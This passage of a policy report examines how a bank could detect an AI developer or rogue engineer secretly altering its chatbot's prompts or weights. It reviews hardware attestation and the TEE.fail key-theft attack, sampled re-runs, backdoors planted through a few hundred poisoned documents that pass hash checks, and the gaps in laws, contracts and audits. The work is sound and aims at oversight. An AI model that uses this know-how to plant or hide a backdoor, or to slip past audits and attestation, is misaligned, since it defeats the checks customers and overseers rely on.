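Attestation fails if someone steals a chip's signing key, because they can then forge statements about software that isn't running. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that steals these keys by observing the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel's protected environment on a fully updated machine, and showed that the problem also affected AMD's equivalent and attestation for Nvidia's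 AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

An engineer who edits prompts remotely could do little with such an attack without an accomplice in the data centre. The company that owns the machines could carry it out much more easily, which is a problem because attestation is supposed to protect customers from that company too.

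Apple has tried to plan for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, checks the server again when it arrives, and has an unaffiliated observer monitor the process. In Google's data centres, it keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data, it also requires proof rooted in at least two independent vendors' hardware, so one stolen key should not be enough. These measures make an attack harder, but customers still have to trust the manufacturers. Anderson and colleagues note that whoever designs the chips can always build in a way to extract data, and Google designs the AI chips that Private AI Compute uses.

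### Checking the calculation itself

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. A server can produce a mathematical proof that an answer came from running a particular set of weights on a particular input, and a customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights. But producing the proof is slow. A 2024 paper on a method called zkLLM reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. Later methods are faster, but a leading chatbot is much larger and people expect an answer within seconds.

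Some related techniques would let a server work on data it can't read, which would stop an insider from singling out the bank by reading its questions. Anderson and colleagues considered these techniques for Google's system but judged them infeasible, because running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks the techniques can currently handle.

Re-running a sample of answers takes much less computing. The service records a hash of the prompt, the settings and the random numbers behind each answer, and an auditor with a trusted copy of the weights repeats some of the calculations. Repeating 1% of them adds at most about 1% to the total computing, and often less, since a model can check an existing answer faster than it can write one. Numerical results differ slightly between chips, so the auditor compares token probabilities instead of expecting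 identical text.

Suppose the auditor re-runs a random 1% of all answers. If someone has altered 50 of the bank's answers, the chance that the auditor re-runs at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500 altered answers, it is over 99%. Unlike tests from an outsider's account, random re-runs can catch a change that affects only one customer, because every answer has the same chance of selection.

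But the auditor also needs to know what the prompt should have been. Re-running the model can expose swapped weights or a tampered sampling program, and resembles Anthropic's prototype for checking outputs against a set of weights. However, if the auditor repeats the calculation with the line about the investment fund included, the results will match. To catch the added line, someone would have to compare the recorded prompt with the one the bank approved. The auditor would also have to read some of the bank's conversations, which a zero-retention agreement may forbid.

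### Why proof of the weights does not rule out a backdoor

A perfect proof that each answer came from weights whose hash is on the developer's public list would show the bank that nobody has swapped the model since the developer approved it. But if someone trained a backdoor into the weights before approval, the listed hash is the hash of the backdoored weights, and every check will pass.

A backdoor may need little bad data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also explain that a backdoor is harder to find than tampering in ordinary software, which is written as explicit instructions, so a reviewer can read a rule that singles out the bank. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and the effect of a few poisoned documents is spread among them with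 no obvious trace.

Publishing the weights' hash therefore gives outsiders much less than publishing a program does. They can confirm that everyone has the same model, but they can't read how it will respond when a question mentions the bank. To find out, they would have to test the model or examine its internal calculations, with the same limits that auditors ran into in earlier experiments.

Attestation makes a backdoor riskier for the person who plants it. The altered weights have to go to everyone who uses the same model, and the developer can't quietly replace them for one customer afterwards. If the bank saves the signed statement with each answer and the developer keeps the old weights, investigators can later test the exact model that answered, as they could with an installed copy of Claude Gov.

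## Law, contracts and outside audits

Suppose the bank can prove from its saved records that someone at the developer altered its chatbot's answers. Whether anyone broke the law depends heavily on whether the company approved the change. US criminal law can apply to an engineer who acted alone, but a change that a company makes to its own service falls mostly under consumer protection law and the bank's contract. Newer AI laws require developers to write safety plans and, in one state, to undergo audits, but legislators wrote those laws with catastrophes in mind rather than harms like a biased recommendation about an investment fund.

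### Computer crime and deception

The main US law against computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contains two offences that might apply to the engineer. One is exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people commit this offence only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A police officer who took money to look up a licence plate was not guilty, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer whose job includes editing customers' prompts could make the same argument.

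The other offence, sending a command to a computer and intentionally causing damage without authorisation, fits better. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or of a system. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT worker who had sabotaged his employer's network. His job gave him full access, but not permission to do that damage. A secret line in a prompt deletes nothing, so a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that it had harmed the system's integrity.

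If the company approved the line, this offence almost certainly does not apply, because the owner of a computer can authorise changes to it. That would change if the developer secretly altered a model on the bank's own machines. Wire fraud law applies to both engineers and companies, but it requires a scheme to get money or property by deception. It could cover the investment fund, but probably not a political slant.

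The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. That would clearly cover a developer that altered customers' answers after telling them it never did. The FTC can also hold a company responsible for failing to control its staff. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's camera company, of giving employees and contractors far too much access to customers' private videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to set up a privacy and security programme. By the same reasoning, the FTC could pursue a developer that let any engineer edit any customer's prompt, although it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

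In Europe, the AI Act comes closer to banning the result. It forbids AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that steered the bank's clients into ruinous investments might break this rule, but one that slightly favoured a decent fund probably would not, because the harm would be too small. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

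The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers to decide which attackers their security must withstand, explicitly including insiders. But the detailed measures concentrate on theft and unauthorised access to unreleased weights, which leaves the same gap as developers' own security frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

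No published enforcement action in the United States or Europe appears to have involved a chatbot whose answers were secretly changed for a particular customer. Any account of how courts would apply these laws to such a case is therefore inference.

### What a customer can put in a contract

Who made the change matters much less in a contract dispute. If the developer promised not to alter the bank's prompt without notice, it has broken the promise even if a rogue engineer added the line and no manager knew. This gives the developer a financial reason to control its staff. But the bank must get the promise first. Suppliers of online software usually reserve the right to update their products, as OpenAI does with the models behind its aliases, and they often limit damages to roughly what the customer has paid over the past year.

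The US government has much more bargaining power than a bank, and its recent purchasing rules show what a customer could ask for. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, tells agencies how to apply an executive order against ideological bias in language models. Under the order, developers may intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers only if these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so they may not supply a model with a hidden slant.

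Agencies must ask every seller for its usage policy, a system card or similar document, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) cites the memorandum in its purchasing guidance.

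These disclosures mainly help agencies check the instructions a company has approved. An engineer could add a line to the prompt the day after an agency read it, and the memorandum only suggests that agencies consider asking for updates when a seller adds new features. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted stronger terms. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have required suppliers to report "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". It would also have required them to keep a log, visible to the government, of any human access to government data.

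The most useful contract term for finding a targeted change was the government's right to run automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Unlike an outsider's tests, these could detect answers altered only for the government. The government could also keep its test questions secret, so a supplier couldn't prepare the system for them.

The March draft required reasonable safeguards against "unauthorized alteration" of government data, which included any system prompts the government submitted. A supplier that let an engineer casually rewrite an agency's prompt would probably have broken this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covered a line the supplier added to its own hidden instructions, since the government did not submit those.

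After objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, it would set these deadlines for telling the government about changes:

| Event | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Planned material change to the service, such as a replacement model | 30 days in advance |
| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | Within 7 days of identifying it |
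| Emergency or unplanned change | Immediately |
| Contractor learns that another company in the supply chain has broken the rules | Within 72 hours |

The revised draft would also bar contractors from embedding partisan judgments through "system prompts, or other configuration methods", as well as through training. It would impose separate duties on the companies that develop, host, configure and deliver the model. Separate duties matter for a service like Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs a model that Anthropic trained, because a rule that bound only the company that signed the contract might not cover the people with access to the model.

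A notice rule works best against a company that wants to stay within its contract. An engineer acting secretly won't send a notice, and the seven-day deadline starts only when the supplier identifies the change. A supplier might also argue that one extra line for one agency isn't "material". The June draft lets suppliers withhold source code, weights and trade secrets, so some might withhold their system prompts as trade secrets.

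GSA asked the public whether the clause adequately covered changes under foreign control that could "covertly affect" the government's data, outputs or decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency was worried about foreign governments, but a dishonest employee of an American company could make the same kind of covert change.

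The clause was still a proposal. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open how the agency would proceed. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several revisions but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

A bank could ask for similar terms without waiting for GSA. Besides notice and the right to test the live service, it should ask for the right to see a list of every setting that applies only to its account.

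### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits examine

Most business customers can't inspect a developer themselves, so they rely on outside audits such as the SOC 2 reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commission. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for these reports. The compulsory criteria on access and changes are broad enough to include prompts, flags, routing rules and weights.

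But the company being examined writes the system description that the auditor uses. If engineers edit prompts with a tool that the description leaves out, the auditor may never look at that tool. The bank should also check whether the report is Type 1, which covers the design of controls on one date, or Type 2, which tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. An optional part of SOC 2, called processing integrity, covers whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised. It is the part closest to the bank's concern, but many reports leave it out.

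Auditors test a sample of changes to see whether the company normally follows its rules. If a company makes 20,000 changes in a year and the auditor examines 40, the chance of examining any particular change is 0.2%. Sampling is a sensible way to discover that engineers often skip reviews, but it is unlikely to find the one time someone skipped a review to alter a customer's answers.

ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and effects on people, and set rules for developing, monitoring and logging them. They return every year, and a certificate normally lasts three years. The company can leave out some of the controls listed in the standard if it justifies the decision. Certification shows that a company has a working process for managing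 AI, but the company can be certified without anyone searching the weights for a backdoor or reading the bank's prompt.

Both audits are more relevant to a secret change made by a lone engineer than to one the company decided to make. They can reveal weak reviews or excessive access, but a change that went through the proper approvals would normally pass.

### State laws on the largest developers

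California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or modification, including by its own staff. This is one of the few legal duties that directly concern insiders who tamper with a model, but it doesn't cover the prompts and flags on a live service.

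In July 2026, Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, that also requires audits. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

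The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. According to the software reseller Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to state officials.

An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. The California, New York and Illinois laws all require frameworks for managing "catastrophic risks" (DLA Piper, 2026). If a company's framework requires two-person approval for every change to its live systems, the auditor will have to check that the company follows this rule, which would also help protect the bank. If the framework covers only weights, the auditor will have little reason to look at prompts. The law also requires a public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but extra instructions for one customer would hardly count.

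Customers can't sue under the Illinois or New York law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They have to rely on state attorneys general to enforce the laws, and those officials may have little interest in a dispute over the answers a chatbot gives one bank. However, New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce that state's law and other AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring.

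Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. These measures might make audits more trustworthy, but neither would require an auditor to check whether a particular customer was getting altered answers.

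### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

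The board committee could help if an executive ordered a secret change, because it is supposed to receive reports directly from the internal team and the outside auditor. But the accord mostly covers what models might do by themselves, such as hacking computers or helping someone make a chemical weapon. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could comply fully with the accord without anyone checking which instructions apply to the bank.

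According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories agreed at a White House meeting on December 3 to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They would also aim to have board committees review their compliance by the January deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could learn much more than an annual auditor, since they would see how staff really make changes. To discover a targeted change, they would need to be able to read production settings and logs without asking the people they were checking. They would also need to be free to report a problem outside the company. An evaluator whose only job was to test new models before release would never see the bank's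 prompt.

### Protection for employees who speak up

If executives order a secret change through the company's normal process, the log will look normal, and the engineers who carry it out may be the only people who can expose it. But an engineer who objects could lose a well-paid job.

Protecting employees from retaliation could make it much more likely that someone reports a secret change. Suppose five employees know about the change, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If fear of being fired reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 23%. Real employees influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative.

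SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. They can sue over retaliation, and a court can order the company to stop it and pay their legal fees, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The Illinois law also protects employees who raise AI safety concerns and requires confidential channels for reporting those concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's internal reporting duties as stronger than those in the other two states.

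An engineer who edits the bank's prompt may not work on catastrophic risks, so a more general law could be more useful. California's labour code protects employees who tell the government, or a manager who can investigate, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law. An engineer who thought the fund recommendation was fraud would have a good claim to protection. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

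All these laws leave a gap when a secret change is legal. If the bank's contract lets the developer alter the service without notice and nobody has made a false statement, an employee who tells the bank about the change may be revealing a trade secret and has no violation to report. A law requiring developers to disclose changes made for a single customer would forbid the secrecy and give employees a violation they could legally report.

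### Whether outside inspection should be compulsory

Compulsory inspection is most justified for changes that a company has itself decided to make. A company can catch a rogue engineer with its own controls, and usually wants to. It has little reason to expose its own secret policy, and under a voluntary scheme it can decide what the inspector sees. Competition may not solve the problem either, because customers can't easily reward honest developers if they can't tell which ones are honest. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that market incentives alone will fund adequate protection against tampering, though they recommend voluntary security standards and government-led exercises instead of compulsory inspections.

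Companies object that inspections cost money. PSC asked GSA for a phased timetable and warned about the burden of compliance. The cost is a serious problem for small suppliers, but much less so for the developers covered by the Illinois audit rule. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company above the $500 million threshold less than 1% of its annual revenue. But it would be wasteful to pay that much if the auditors never looked at customers' settings.

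Developers also have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of their security could help attackers, and competitors would want to read their prompts. Illinois therefore lets companies redact the public version of the audit report. But too much secrecy makes an inspection useless to customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected in September that the federal government was keeping its framework for reviewing new models confidential, and asked the president to publish it. Customers can accept never seeing the evidence, but they need to know what the inspector checked.

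The bank's privacy is a harder problem, because an inspector who read its conversations would create a new risk of leaks. For most purposes, inspectors could instead choose accounts at random and ask the developer to justify every setting that applies only to those accounts. Even a prompt can contain confidential material, so the bank should be able to approve or supervise any inspection of it. Under GSA's June draft, logs would similarly record how a system processed government data without containing the data itself. Inspectors would need to read answers only if they were looking for a backdoor or investigating a complaint.

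An inspector could also face political pressure. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the federal bodies that can now evaluate leading models all belong to the executive branch, which also awards AI companies contracts and controls export licences for the chips they sell abroad or buy. A company might bias its model to please officials without being ordered to, and an evaluator who answered to those officials would have little incentive to report it. Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to set up its own technical team. They argue that this could also help companies resist pressure, because companies could say that the evaluators would discover any hidden loyalty.

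One proposal is that, until Congress acts, independent researchers test the commercial models that many government offices use. These tests could reveal a bias built into a model for every customer, but not one added for a single office.
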